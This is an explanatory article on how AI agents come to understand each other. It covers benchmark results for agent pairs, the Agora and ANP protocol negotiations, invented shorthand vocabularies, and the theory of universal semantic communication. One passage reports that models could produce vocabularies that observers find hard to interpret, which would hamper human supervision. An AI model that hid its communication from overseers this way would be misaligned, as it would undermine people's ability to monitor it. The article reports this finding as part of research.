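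None of these instructions defines a word or a coordinate system, so a standard could require them whatever the agents discuss. Following them would have given the two copies of Grok 3 several chances to notice that they were reading coordinates differently.

Speaking order mattered less in this study. Sun and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with three stronger ones. The pair with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.73 whichever agent spoke first. The pair with GPT-5 scored slightly higher when the weak model spoke first (0.76) than when GPT-5 did (0.71). Three pairings are limited evidence, but they suggest that the advantage of having the stronger model speak first depends on the task.

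In other recent tests, an agent's success with one partner was a poor predictor of its success with another. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a computer game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Success rates ranged from 6.4% to 40.9% across all pairings. As the player who sees the bomb, Anthropic's Sonnet succeeded 39.1% of the time with a copy of itself and 40.9% with a Gemini model, but only 20.9–32.7% with the other models.

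*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) includes a task closer to the case where agents lack a shared vocabulary. One agent has to describe abstract figures, which have no ready names, so that its partner can put the right ones in order. Pairs of GPT-4o agents succeeded in 34% of attempts, compared with 78–96% for people in related experiments. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some of the failures came from misreading the images, so this result is a poor guide to current models. Across this and three other puzzles, Hernandez and Wilson found that agents were often too compliant and kept repeating approaches that had failed. Instructions aimed at these faults raised the overall success rate from 60.5% to 70.5%.

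Talking can also make agents less effective. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), agents in a simulated physical environment got in each other's way less when they could talk, but they completed fewer tasks. They told each other about objects that none of them had observed, then made plans that relied on those objects.

### Agora: from English to a written protocol

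Even when two agents understand each other, communicating in English takes a lot of computation, because a language model has to write and interpret every message. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora, a system in which agents use English to negotiate a way of communicating that takes less computation.

In their example, a Llama 3 agent manages bookings for guided tours in London and a GPT-4o agent provides weather forecasts. At first, the tour agent asks for each forecast and the weather agent replies, both in English. After several exchanges, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. It finds none, so it proposes one.

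The negotiation takes three messages. The tour agent proposes to send a date and location and receive the temperature, precipitation and weather condition. The weather agent specifies that dates will be written as year-month-day, temperatures will be in degrees Celsius, precipitation will be in millimetres, and the condition will be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". The tour agent accepts and writes out the final version.

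This text becomes a protocol document, which should contain everything another agent needs to use the protocol. Agora identifies each document by its hash, a short string computed from the text with a standard formula. Changing the wording changes the hash, so two agents that quote the same hash can assume they have the same document. They don't need a central body to assign names or version numbers.

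Each agent then writes a routine, an ordinary program that handles its side of the exchange. From then on, the tour agent sends the hash, one or more addresses where the document is available, and the date and location. If the weather agent recognizes the hash, its routine answers without calling the language model. An agent that doesn't have the document can download it, check the hash, and either use the protocol or reject the request. If a routine fails, or a request is too unusual to justify a protocol, the agents go back to English.

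A matching hash guarantees that two agents have the same text, but they may still interpret it differently. The weather document defines the location only as a string, so a request for "Springfield" is as ambiguous as it was in English. The agents may also draw the line between "cloudy" and "rainy" in different places, and an agent can measure that disagreement by asking about particular cases.

### What the negotiation costs

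Negotiating the weather protocol and writing both routines cost $0.043 in language-model fees, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. If running the routines costs almost nothing, the protocol saves money by the third time the agents use it.

Marro and colleagues also built a network of 100 agents, of which 85 made requests and 15 provided services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. They ran 1,000 requests twice, which cost $36.23 with English alone and $7.67 with Agora, about a fifth as much. Agents looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges on the same kind of task with the same service, and negotiated a new one after five. They could also publish their documents in shared databases, so agents that had never met could use a protocol that others had worked out.

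Negotiating new protocols accounted for 6% of Agora's costs, less than a third of the 22% spent on checking whether existing protocols were suitable. Messages in English accounted for 54%, and writing the routines for 17%.

The prices and models date from 2024, but negotiating a protocol still saves an agent money if it makes the same kind of request often enough. The researchers gave some agents far more requests than others, which favours a system whose savings come from repeated requests. A traveller who books one unusual trip would gain nothing from negotiating a protocol. First contact was also easier than it might be elsewhere, because the researchers told the agents where to find one another and gave them a simple protocol for longer conversations in English.

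### ANP adds a test

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), from an open-source community, uses a similar procedure called a meta-protocol, meaning a protocol for choosing protocols. As Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, one agent states in ordinary language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and proposes one or more formats. The other can accept, refuse or make a counterproposal. Once they agree, each generates code for its own side.

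ANP then requires the agents to agree on test data, run their new programs against each other and fix any errors before they begin real work. The weather example had no such step. If the weather agent's code returned Fahrenheit by mistake, a forecast of 70 degrees for London in January would reveal the error.

A joint test can find only the differences that change the results on its test data. Two maze agents that read coordinates in different orders would pass a test on (1, 1) and (5, 5), and then go to the wrong cells elsewhere. Test data should therefore include cases where the likely misreadings give different answers, such as a cell off the diagonal or a town whose name occurs in several states.

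When the agents' needs change, they have to repeat the process. If the weather agent wants to add "foggy" to its four conditions, for example, the agents have to agree on the change, generate new code and test again. Anyone else who uses the old document has to decide whether to switch. Chang and colleagues warn that negotiating before every exchange would be slow and extremely costly, so they recommend that agents save, reuse and share the results. They leave open how to reward agents for sharing and how a network should choose among competing protocols. They also give no measurements, so the cost of the extra testing is unknown.

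### Shorthand that outsiders can't follow

Agents can depart from ordinary language in a less orderly way, by inventing words. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, using models that interpret both images and text. In their version of the signalling game, a sender describes one of ten pictures and a receiver must pick it out. The researchers prompted the models to devise a concise vocabulary for the pictures and did not train them further.

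The models invented a shorthand that sometimes worked better than ordinary English of the same length. When descriptions of flags were about ten characters long, pairs of GPT-4o agents chose correctly 89% of the time using the shorthand and 79% of the time using English.

When receivers didn't know the sender was using a special vocabulary, their accuracy fell by about 10–15 percentage points on flags, so they could still follow many of the messages. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, it fell by 30–40 points. When asked, the models could also produce vocabularies that an observer would find hard to interpret, which would make such conversations difficult for people to supervise.

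In that part of the study, two copies of the same model could often understand each other even when they had invented their vocabularies separately. Pairs of GPT-4o reached 71% accuracy on flags, compared with 10% for guessing. Pairs of different models did much worse, but improved considerably when the sender shared its vocabulary with the receiver. An agent that has developed a shorthand with its usual partners should therefore send a glossary when it meets an unfamiliar agent, or go back to plain English.

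## Can success with an unknown but helpful counterpart be guaranteed?

An agent can't fall back on plain English if its counterpart doesn't know English. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) considered an extreme case in which Alice, an extraterrestrial, contacts Bob, on Earth, by radio, and they have no language in common. They also had a practical concern. A computer that has to use a new printer normally downloads a driver written by someone who knows both machines, and Juba and Sudan wanted to know how much the machines could do without that third party.

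*Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008) presents the first result, which covers only the goal of getting answers to hard computational problems. Goldreich and colleagues extended the result to goals in general, provided the agent can sense its progress.

### Agent, counterpart and referee

The theory involves an agent, its counterpart and an environment, which is everything else, including the paper in the tray, the warehouse floor and the program that gave the agent its task. All three exchange messages in rounds. Each follows a strategy, a rule that determines its new state and next messages from its current state and the messages it has just received. Physical effects count as messages, so a printed page is a message from the printer to the environment.

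A goal must stay the same regardless of the language the two sides use. "Send the printer the right file" doesn't meet this requirement because the right file depends on the printer. Goldreich and colleagues therefore define success by a referee, a rule that depends only on the environment. For printing, the referee compares the printed page with the original image. A goal consists of this rule and a description of how the environment can behave. The referee is a mathematical device, and the agent may never learn its verdict.

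Some goals end, such as printing one document. The agent must stop at some point, and the referee judges the state of the environment when it does. Other goals, such as running an office's print queue, go on forever. For these, the referee allows any finite number of failures, so the agent succeeds if its mistakes eventually stop.

A counterpart is helpful if at least one feasible strategy would achieve the goal with it, whatever state the counterpart starts in. "Feasible" usually means that the strategy's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The condition about starting states excludes some counterparts that know everything but are useless. In an example from Juba and Sudan, Alice knows every answer but reverses some of them according to a secret coin toss for each round. Someone who knew the toss for one round could use her answer in that round, but no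 strategy works with her at every point in the conversation.

A universal strategy achieves the goal with every helpful counterpart. To make this possible, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Brief Announcement*, consider only "forgiving" goals, in which no early mistake rules out later success. Wasting a page, for example, doesn't prevent later success. Letting a load of frozen fish thaw does if the goal is to save that load, but not if the goal is for deliveries to go right in the long run. Anyone applying the theory to a real agent should first check that the goal is forgiving, because the method relies on trial and error.

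### What the agent has to be able to sense

A helpful counterpart does not by itself guarantee success. Goldreich and colleagues describe two printers that receive a 0 or a 1 in each round. One prints what it receives and the other prints the opposite. Both are helpful, since an agent that knew which one it had could always get the right result. But an agent that doesn't know, and can't see the output, has no strategy that works with both, because whatever it sends, one of them will print the wrong digit. If the environment reports whether the last digit came out right, the agent can start by assuming it has the first printer, and switch to assuming it has the second if the report is bad.

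In the theory, such feedback is an example of sensing. A sensor takes what the agent has observed so far and outputs yes or no. The agent's designers have to build it from information available to the agent, and it needs two properties.

Safety means that a yes from the sensor is reliable. For a goal that ends, the sensor gives a yes only if the agent has succeeded, apart from very rare errors. For an endless goal, the sensor must keep giving a no from time to time as long as the agent is failing.

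Viability means that some feasible strategy, used with the counterpart in question, makes the sensor output "yes". For an endless goal, this strategy must eventually stop triggering a "no".

A sensor may miss some successes. Juba gives the example of an agent that controls a warehouse robot over a network and can't see where the robot puts down the goods. The robot may deliver them correctly without the agent knowing. Missing a success is acceptable as long as the agent can do something further that lets the sensor detect it, such as moving whatever blocks the view or having another robot confirm the delivery.

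Either property is easy to get without the other, as these sensors for a printing agent show.

| The sensor gives a yes | Safe? | Viable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | No | Yes | The agent keeps the first format it tries, even if every page is blank |
| Never | Yes | No | The agent abandons every format, including the right one |
| When the printer reports "job complete" | No | Yes | The agent may settle on a format that prints gibberish |
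| When a camera sees a page that matches the image | Yes | Yes | The agent abandons the wrong formats and keeps the right one |

Like a printer's "job complete" message, the "completed" state in A2A doesn't guarantee that the task was done correctly. A travel-booking agent may set it after booking the wrong flight.

### Eight formats and one printer

Goldreich and colleagues' main theorem is that if a safe and viable sensor exists for a goal and a set of counterparts, a single strategy achieves the goal with every counterpart in the set. They prove it by constructing the strategy. The agent lists all the feasible strategies and tries them in turn, switching to the next whenever the sensor indicates failure.

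Suppose an agent has a long series of pages to print and knows eight formats, but the printer accepts only the sixth. A camera compares each page with the original. The agent sends page 1 in the first format, gets a blank sheet and switches to the next. Pages 2 to 5 fail too. Page 6 comes out correctly, so the agent prints everything else in the sixth format, having wasted five pages. At worst it would have wasted seven, and if all eight formats were equally likely it would waste 3.5 on average.

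The agent can choose the order of the list. Goldreich and colleagues recommend putting the most likely strategy first. If the guess is correct, the agent loses nothing, and otherwise it can still try the rest of the list.

The general proof uses the sensor's two properties. Because the sensor is safe, the agent can't stay forever with a failing strategy. The sensor is also viable, so the list contains a strategy that it will not reject once the agent reaches it. The agent therefore switches only a finite number of times and ends up with a strategy that works, which may not be the one its designers expected. If the printer could also read the third format, the agent would stop there and never try the sixth.

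The proof allows for complications found in real devices. For example, the printer may still hold half a job in the previous format, which spoils the next two pages even when the new format is right. The agent then has to ignore the sensor for two pages after each switch. Each wrong format now wastes three pages, and the sixth format may spoil two before it starts working, so the agent can waste 17 pages instead of five.

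The sensor may also reject a good strategy by mistake, and an agent that went through the list only once would never return to it. The agent in the proof therefore returns to each strategy repeatedly, trying them in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The theorem requires the right strategy to survive at least two times in three, so the chance that the agent wrongly abandons it ten times in a row is at most 1 in 59,049.

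In most problems, the agent has infinitely many strategies to choose from, because a strategy is a program. But each program is a finite text, so the agent can try them from shortest to longest and eventually reach the right one. This may take so long that the guarantee is worthless in practice. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, name inefficiency as a principal criticism of the theory.

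Goals that end need a different schedule, because the agent might otherwise get stuck on a program that never finishes. In Juba and Sudan's version, the agent works in phases, each time adding one program and doubling the time it gives to the earlier ones. In the fourth phase, the first program runs for eight steps, the second for four, the third for two and the fourth for one. The agent stops when the sensor outputs yes.

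### When an agent can do without sensing

For goals that end, Juba reports that a strategy that works with every counterpart in a set exists if and only if there is a sensor that is safe and viable for that set. The "only if" half follows from the need to stop. If an agent always stops, and has always succeeded when it does, then its stopping is a reliable sign of success.

Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* illustrates this with a tourist who asks for directions in a city whose language she doesn't know. She can try one interpretation of the reply after another until she arrives, but only if she can recognize her destination. Otherwise she wouldn't know if an interpretation had led her to the wrong place.

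An agent with an endless goal never has to stop, so it may not need to know whether it has succeeded. Suppose it has to print a new image every day, has no camera to check the output, and succeeds on any day when it prints at least one correct copy, however many bad ones it also prints. It uses the first format on the first day, the first two on the second day, and so on. If the printer accepts the sixth format, every day from the sixth onwards will produce a correct copy, though the agent will never find out which one it was. Goldreich and colleagues use this method to prove that universal strategies can exist without any feedback, provided the goal allows any number of failed attempts alongside a successful one.

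With only eight formats, the agent could even print a single document this way and then stop, because one of the eight copies must be right. Reaching the end of the list would serve as its sensor, but an unlimited list has no end.

For most real goals, bad copies matter. An agent that booked a flight to every Springfield would certainly get its customer a seat on the right plane, but she would have to pay for the others. Even for an endless goal, sensing lets the agent limit how many times it fails, whereas without sensing the theorem guarantees only that the number of failures is finite.

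### Why a sensor has to withstand dishonest counterparts

Limiting a sensor to helpful counterparts may not make it easier to design. A counterpart is "helpful" if somebody could achieve the goal with it, and it may still treat everyone else badly.

An online print shop might send customers a photograph of each finished page. If an order is shorter than 1,000 characters, the shop prints nothing and sends a forged photograph. If the order is longer, the shop prints the page properly and ignores any padding. This shop is helpful by the definition because a customer who padded every order would get every page, but an agent that writes short orders will get forged photographs.

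Goldreich and colleagues generalize this kind of example by proving that a sensor that is safe with all helpful counterparts is safe with all counterparts. If a completely dishonest shop could fool the sensor, it would do so within a finite number of rounds, during which the agent's messages would probably stay below some length. A second shop could behave like the dishonest one for orders up to that length and serve longer orders honestly. This second shop would be helpful but would fool the sensor in the same way, so the sensor would not be safe with all helpful counterparts.

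The strength of the conclusion depends on the range of counterparts the agent might meet. An agent that will only meet printers from three reputable makers can probably rely on a "job complete" message, but one that must work with anyone who could possibly help needs evidence that a liar couldn't forge. Juba concludes that such agents will need cryptography when their goals involve information. In his design for network software that repairs its own incompatibilities, the sensing depends on security features already in IPsec, an extension to the internet protocol.

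### Answers to problems the agent can't solve

In Juba and Sudan's first result, Bob wants a yes or no answer to a question that is too hard for him, so he can't check the answer by working it out. He also has no physical result to inspect. Alice has unlimited computing power. Bob can make random choices but has only a feasible amount of time.

The result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A computer can do this by exploring every line of play, which may take extremely long but requires storing only one line at a time.

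Bob's sensor is an interactive proof, in which he asks Alice a series of partly random questions about her claim and checks that her answers are consistent. A capable and honest expert can always pass if the claim is true, but even a liar with unlimited computing power will almost certainly fail if it is false. By 1992, Adi Shamir and others had proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE.

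Juba and Sudan combine these proofs with the search. Bob picks a possible way of interpreting Alice and uses it to ask her the questions and read her replies. The problem they choose is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. The questions in the proof can therefore be translated into further instances of the same problem, so an Alice who can solve the problem can also supply the proof. Her replies pass Bob's checks if his interpretation is correct, but a wrong interpretation may turn them into nonsense, which almost never passes. He tests both "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no", and accepts whichever one Alice can prove.

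No universal strategy exists for problems outside PSPACE. A Bob whom nobody could fool would amount to an interactive proof, and interactive proofs exist only for problems in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan show that letting Bob be gullible doesn't help, because for every Bob there is an Alice who could help someone else but misleads him. Juba and Sudan suggest that detecting viruses may be a problem of this kind. If so, even an Alice who could always recognize a virus couldn't pass that ability on to every Bob.

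The same boundary applies to a Bob who understands Alice perfectly but doesn't trust her, because interactive proofs were invented for that situation. For this goal, then, lacking a common language rules out no more problems than lacking trust would, although Bob may need far more time.

### Does the counterpart have to be vastly stronger?

Critics objected that this result needs an implausible Alice, one who can solve problems that probably no real computer can solve in a reasonable time. The objection is fair to the first paper, but in it Juba and Sudan also considered an Alice with no more computing power than Bob. Over the years, she has collected solutions to some difficult puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Bob looks for one translation that puts his puzzles into her language and another that turns her replies into solutions, and he gets correct solutions to a reasonable share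 of his puzzles.

The general theory by Goldreich and colleagues no longer requires the counterpart to have more computing power than the agent. The counterpart only has to provide some benefit that the agent can't obtain alone and can sense when it arrives. An office printer, for example, has far less computing power than the computer that uses it, but it has ink and paper. The counterpart may also help simply because it is in a different place or has access to different information.

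Juba describes a case in between, where an agent with very little memory hands a long calculation to a cloud service. The agent gets a record of every step and checks whether randomly chosen steps follow from the ones before them. It has to remember only its place in the record and a small part of the calculation. If one step in a thousand is false, 3,000 independent checks will find a false step about 95% of the time. The cloud service needs more memory than the agent, but no superhuman ability.

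### Is this only trial and error?

Goldreich and colleagues accept the description. They call their method "try and check" and don't recommend building it as it stands. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey of later work, says that the theory can guide the design of only very simple systems, such as a computer communicating with a printer, but that it laid the foundation for later research on goals in communication.

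The check is the less obvious half of the method. The two teams behind the Mars Climate Orbiter's software used only two systems of units, so a search would have ended after one switch, but they had no check that exposed the mismatch in time. Bob searches through a plain list of programs, while his check relies on one of the major theorems of computer science. The theory separates the search from the check, so designers can see where to put their effort. For example, a booking service can let a customer's agent look up the ticket with the airline, which gives the agent a much better sensor than a "completed" message.

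The universal strategy acts on its current guess about the printer's format and drops that guess when it finds evidence against it. Goldreich and colleagues point out that people do much the same. A more cautious agent that waited until it was certain of the format would never print anything.

### Does success count as understanding?

An agent can print all its pages without understanding anything else about the printer, and Juba and Sudan concede that Bob can succeed without learning Alice's language. In their example, Alice has swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise", and the conversation makes sense to both sides unless something in it depends on which is which. They argue that any workable theory must count this as success because neither party could tell the difference.

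*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) proposes a practical definition of understanding. If Bob achieves a goal that seems to require communicating with someone who understands him, then Bob understands Alice as far as that goal is concerned. Sudan adds that a tourist who leaves a city without learning most of its vocabulary has not failed, since she needed only the words for getting to her destination. Goldreich and colleagues likewise consider a translation dictionary good if an agent that passes every message through it achieves its goal.

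Such success proves more when the goal is more demanding. Juba and Sudan suggest a game that would test more than using a printer does. Bob sends Alice a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. He asks her to pick a random number, send him the result of applying the function to it, and only then send the number itself. Bob can't work out the number from the result, but he can easily check it once she sends it. Alice could hardly have produced a matching pair without following at least the instruction to compute the function.

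The definition is less reassuring when conditions change. If the warehouse agent has been reading the letter A as "open bay 1", deliveries will go wrong as soon as the freezer moves to another bay. An agent with an endless goal can recover because its sensor is still running, so the first wrong delivery produces a no and restarts the search. But the fish in that delivery may spoil, which an agent that knew what A meant might have prevented.

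### When both sides have goals

So far the counterpart has had no goal of its own. Goldreich and colleagues also outline a symmetric version, in which the counterpart might, for instance, expect payment for its help. The referee then judges each party separately, and each party needs a sensor for its own goal. If the printer belongs to a shop, the agent checks the printed pages and the shop checks its bank account for the payment.

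The main theorem applies to each side separately. If both sides have safe and viable sensing, each has a strategy that achieves its own goal with any counterpart that is helpful for that goal. If each side's strategy is also helpful for the other's goal, both sides achieve their goals, and neither needs to know the other's strategy in advance.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two sides will help each other, and they may not even when each is helpful by the definition. A shop that prints only after payment is helpful, because a customer can get the pages by paying first. A customer who pays only after receiving the pages is also helpful, because a shop can get the money by printing first. If these two meet, each waits for the other to act first, so the pages are never printed and the shop is never paid.

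Two parties can get stuck even when they want the same thing. Suppose the delivery agent and the warehouse agent have only two codes and start with different ones. The first delivery fails, and both switch codes. Each is then using the code the other has just dropped, so the second delivery also fails, and they switch again. Either agent would have succeeded on the second delivery if the other had kept its code. Goldreich and colleagues leave open which kinds of agents can have strategies that are universal for their own goals and also helpful to the other side.

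## How long must trial and error take?

How long the universal strategy takes depends on how far down the agent's list the right strategy comes. A list of eight printer formats is short, but an agent that knows nothing about its counterpart must try all programs from shortest to longest, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. A 20-bit program comes after 1,048,575 shorter bit strings. A 100-byte program, tiny for a printer driver, comes after more than 10^240.

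Each wrong strategy also keeps failing until the sensor reacts. A camera over the printer's tray catches the first bad page, but a traveller may learn only on landing that her ticket was for the wrong Springfield, and by then her agent may have booked ten more trips the same way. Goldreich and colleagues prove that, with a reliable sensor, the total number of failures is at most about four times the sum of these delays over all the strategies the agent tries.

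The agent goes through this trial and error once for each counterpart, however large its later tasks are. The time it takes is therefore a constant in the theory, which is why the universal strategy counts as efficient there.

### Why no strategy can avoid the search

Suppose a warehouse agent ignores every message that doesn't start with a secret string of k bits. It still counts as helpful, because a delivery agent that knew the string could work with it. A universal strategy therefore has to succeed with this warehouse agent and with every other one that requires a different string.

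There are 2^k possible strings, and each message can open with only one of them. If all are equally likely, an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 2^(k−1) attempts on average, which is roughly 524,000 for k = 20 and over 500 million for k = 30.

A cleverer agent does no better, because every wrong guess meets the same silence. Goldreich and colleagues' proof compares the warehouse agent with a counterpart that only ever sends blank messages. Until the agent hits on the right string, it can't tell the two apart, so it learns nothing except that one more string was wrong. After 2^(k−1) rounds, it still has at least an even chance of being locked out, which gives at least 2^(k−2) expected failures. (Their general bound is lower, 2^((k−3)/2), because some referees withhold their verdict for long stretches and the definition counts only some of those rounds as errors. The agent has to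 make just as many guesses.)

Juba and Sudan prove a similar result for an agent that wants answers to hard computational problems. An agent that got past every password much faster would have to be able to solve the problems without help.

Designers can create the same obstacle without meaning to keep anyone out. Juba points out that some protocols use a "magic string" to identify themselves, and the counterpart ignores anyone who leaves it out. PostScript printers, for example, expect files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". Those ten characters take up 80 bits, so an agent that guessed bits at random, a billion times a second, would need about 19 million years on average to find them. An agent can avoid this search by reading the manual.

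Juba concludes that a faster strategy needs some knowledge of the counterpart. English supplies much of this knowledge when both agents run on language models. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Universal semantic communication*, Juba considers trial and error too slow for practical use between agents without such a common background, and he proposes two remedies. One relies on what the counterpart's designer expected, and the other relies on the right strategy being simple.

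### What the designer expected

Nobody wants an agent that can quickly break into any password-protected system. If the warehouse's string is there for security, its designer intended the search to be hopelessly long, but if the designer assumed any sensible customer would know the string, the long search is a design flaw. Juba and Sudan wanted a theory that could distinguish these cases.

They decided to let each side have its own beliefs about which strategies are natural, and to measure how far those beliefs agree. They had first considered assuming that the right strategy has a short description, but a description that is short in the agent's programming language may be long in the designer's. They could also have required counterparts to use something like a natural language, or to announce their protocol first, but then the strategy would no longer be universal.

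The designer's belief is a probability distribution over the strategies that customers will use. The agent's belief is a distribution over the strategies it thinks a typical counterpart serves, and the agent must be able to sample from it. Suppose there are three ways to send a warehouse a delivery list.

| Way of sending the list | Agent's belief | Designer's belief | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
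| Plain English | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| JSON, a text format with labelled fields | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Spreadsheet rows | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The agreement, α, is the sum of the last column, here 0.5. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the table the differences are 50, 40 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is also 0.5.

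The agent draws a strategy from its own belief, runs it for a limited time, checks the result with its sensor and draws again if the strategy fails. Suppose customers drawn from the designer's belief need one minute on average. At most a quarter of them can need more than four minutes, or the average would exceed one minute. Even if all these slow customers are in the half where the two beliefs agree, at least a quarter of the agent's draws will succeed within four minutes. The agent therefore needs about four draws of up to four minutes each, or up to about 16 minutes in total.

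In general, the agent needs about 2/α draws, each lasting up to 2/α times the average customer's time. Because it doesn't know α in advance, it must also try different combinations of time limits and numbers of draws. Juba and Sudan's bound on the overhead is therefore proportional to ((1/α) × log(1/α))², multiplied by the time needed to check the answers.

This is a great improvement when the two beliefs overlap substantially. But if the designer picked a 20-bit string at random, the agreement is about one in a million and the search is again impractical.

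An agent that can't decide between two ideas of what is natural can give them equal weight. At worst, this halves its agreement with the designer, so the overhead rises a little more than fourfold. That is a small increase for covering a second possibility, but hedging between a thousand ideas would add far more overhead.

The counterpart's designer can help by making it serve many kinds of customer. Juba and Sudan's practical example is USB. When someone plugs in a device such as a printer or a memory stick, the device identifies itself and the laptop looks up the instructions for it in a large list. They also construct a counterpart that serves exponentially many kinds of customer. Each customer names the type of problem it will send, and the counterpart translates that type into one it can solve. This requires a common way of naming the types, as USB requires a common way of identifying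 devices.

Juba and Vempala's *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* shows that some common belief is unavoidable. Suppose the counterparts in a group all look the same to an agent until it gets through to one, and that whatever distribution the agent draws from, at least one of them gives it at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt. The agent then needs at least 334 attempts to have at least an even chance with every counterpart in the group.

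The method suits goals that end, such as getting one answer, but gives no finite bound on errors for an endless series of deliveries. Juba also acknowledged in 2013 that nobody knew how to design counterparts that efficiently serve a broad, natural range of customers, except for trivial goals.

### Learning from each mistake

An agent that tries a list of possible strategies one at a time rules out one strategy with each failure. If the strategies have a common structure, one failure can rule out many.

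Suppose a warehouse agent sends the weight of each pallet, and the delivery agent must reply 1 to request a forklift or 0 to do without. Every pallet above a cut-off weight needs a forklift, but the delivery agent knows only that the cut-off is one of 1,024 values. If it tries the values in order, it could make 1,023 mistakes. If it always uses the middle value of those still possible, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most ten.

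This is an example of mistake-bounded online learning, a model from the 1970s. In each trial, a learner receives an input, predicts the output of an unknown function and finds out whether it was right. A good learner makes few mistakes in total, whatever the inputs and their order.

Juba and Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, finding a universal strategy is the same problem as learning to predict an unknown function. Each exchange must consist of one incoming message and one reply, the sensor must give feedback immediately, and some strategy in a known class must always get positive feedback. The incoming message is then the learner's input, the reply is its prediction, and the unknown function is the strategy that always gets positive feedback.

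In communication, the sensor may accept a reply that this strategy would not have given, because several replies can work. Juba and Vempala therefore use a learner that changes its strategy only after the sensor rejects a reply. If it makes at most m mistakes as a learner, it makes at most m + 1 errors in communication, because the sensor may fail to detect one error.

Conversely, any such learning problem can become a communication problem in which the environment sends the inputs and the referee requires the right outputs. So if a class of functions has no efficient learner, no method that relies only on such a sensor will be efficient for the corresponding strategies.

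The forklift rule can be more complicated and still be easy to learn. The warehouse might multiply the weight, height and other measurements by different coefficients, and require a forklift if the sum reaches a cut-off. Each mistake rules out some combinations of coefficients and cut-off. With ten measurements, and 1,023 possible values for each coefficient and the cut-off, there are more than 10^33 combinations, but Juba and Vempala's bound on the number of mistakes is only about 1,100 times a constant. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of measurements and doesn't depend on the length of the incoming messages. Goldreich and colleagues had conjectured that simple strategies would allow this kind of reduction.

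The saving depends on there being only two possible replies, because if 0 is wrong, 1 must be right. With a million possible replies, being told "wrong" rules out only one of them for that message.

Juba and Vempala show how much the detail of feedback matters, using a task in which each bit of the correct reply depends on whether an odd number of certain bits in the incoming message are 1s. With 20-bit messages, an agent whose sensor reports only whether a reply is right or wrong can be forced to make about 524,000 mistakes, which is about the average number of wrong guesses it takes to find a 20-bit password. If the sensor also identifies one wrong bit in the reply, the agent makes at most 400 mistakes.

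Each correction to a bit of the reply gives the agent an equation about which of the 20 incoming bits affect that bit. The agent's replies already fit all the equations it has, so every mistake must add one that the others don't imply. Twenty such equations determine how one bit of the reply depends on the incoming bits, and the reply has 20 bits.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of feedback for an agent that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S options for each step. Its measure is roughly the number of attempts in a row from which the agent can still learn something new each time. The last column applies the paper's formulas, without constant factors, to a booking request with four fields and ten possible formats for each field.

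| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Difficulty grows with | Four fields, ten formats |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| The correction for that step | L | 4 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

An MCP server that rejects a request and lists the versions it supports gives feedback of the third kind. Designers can therefore save unfamiliar agents a lot of searching by writing better error messages. But Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can interpret the feedback well enough to rule out wrong hypotheses. An agent that receives an error message in an unknown code may learn only that something went wrong.

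### A network connection that patches itself

*Reliable end-user communication under a changing packet network protocol* (Juba, 2011) applies the theory to a practical problem. The internet carries data in packets, and the Internet Protocol (IP) defines their layout. Suppose two devices want to keep exchanging messages across a network that switches to a new layout and starts to drop or misdeliver packets in the old one. The network is the counterpart in this case.

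The move from IPv4 to IPv6 suggested the problem. Engineers have handled the move by running both versions side by side, but this makes the network more complicated with each new version, and old devices still can't reach those that use only the new one. Owners can't be expected to update every networked lamp and lock by hand, and sending updates over the network would give attackers a way into all of them.

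The devices first need a sensor. IP doesn't provide one because it never confirms that a packet has arrived. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which usually runs on top of IP, the receiving device sends back an acknowledgement. If both devices run a modified version of TCP, the sender can therefore tell when a new packet layout has worked.

The receiver must also check whether it has decoded a packet correctly, since a wrong layout could turn one message into another. In Juba's solution, the sender attaches a tag, a short string computed from the message with a secret hash function that the two devices share. The receiver decodes the packet, computes the tag from the result and compares it with the one attached. A wrong decoding will almost never produce a matching tag. IPsec, the security extension to IP, already offers much the same feature.

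The proof that tags are reliable requires packet layouts that a program can produce in a single pass through the data with limited memory. The tag must also be long enough to guard against every possible message and every wrong patch, so longer messages and patches require a longer tag.

The devices then search for a patch, a short program that converts old packets into new ones. If the patch is 12 bits long, there are only 4,096 candidates of that length, even if the complete networking software runs to millions of bits. A short patch cannot contain a long password. The new layout might need 96 more address bits. A short patch can add them if they are all zeros, but if they are arbitrary, the devices have to guess them.

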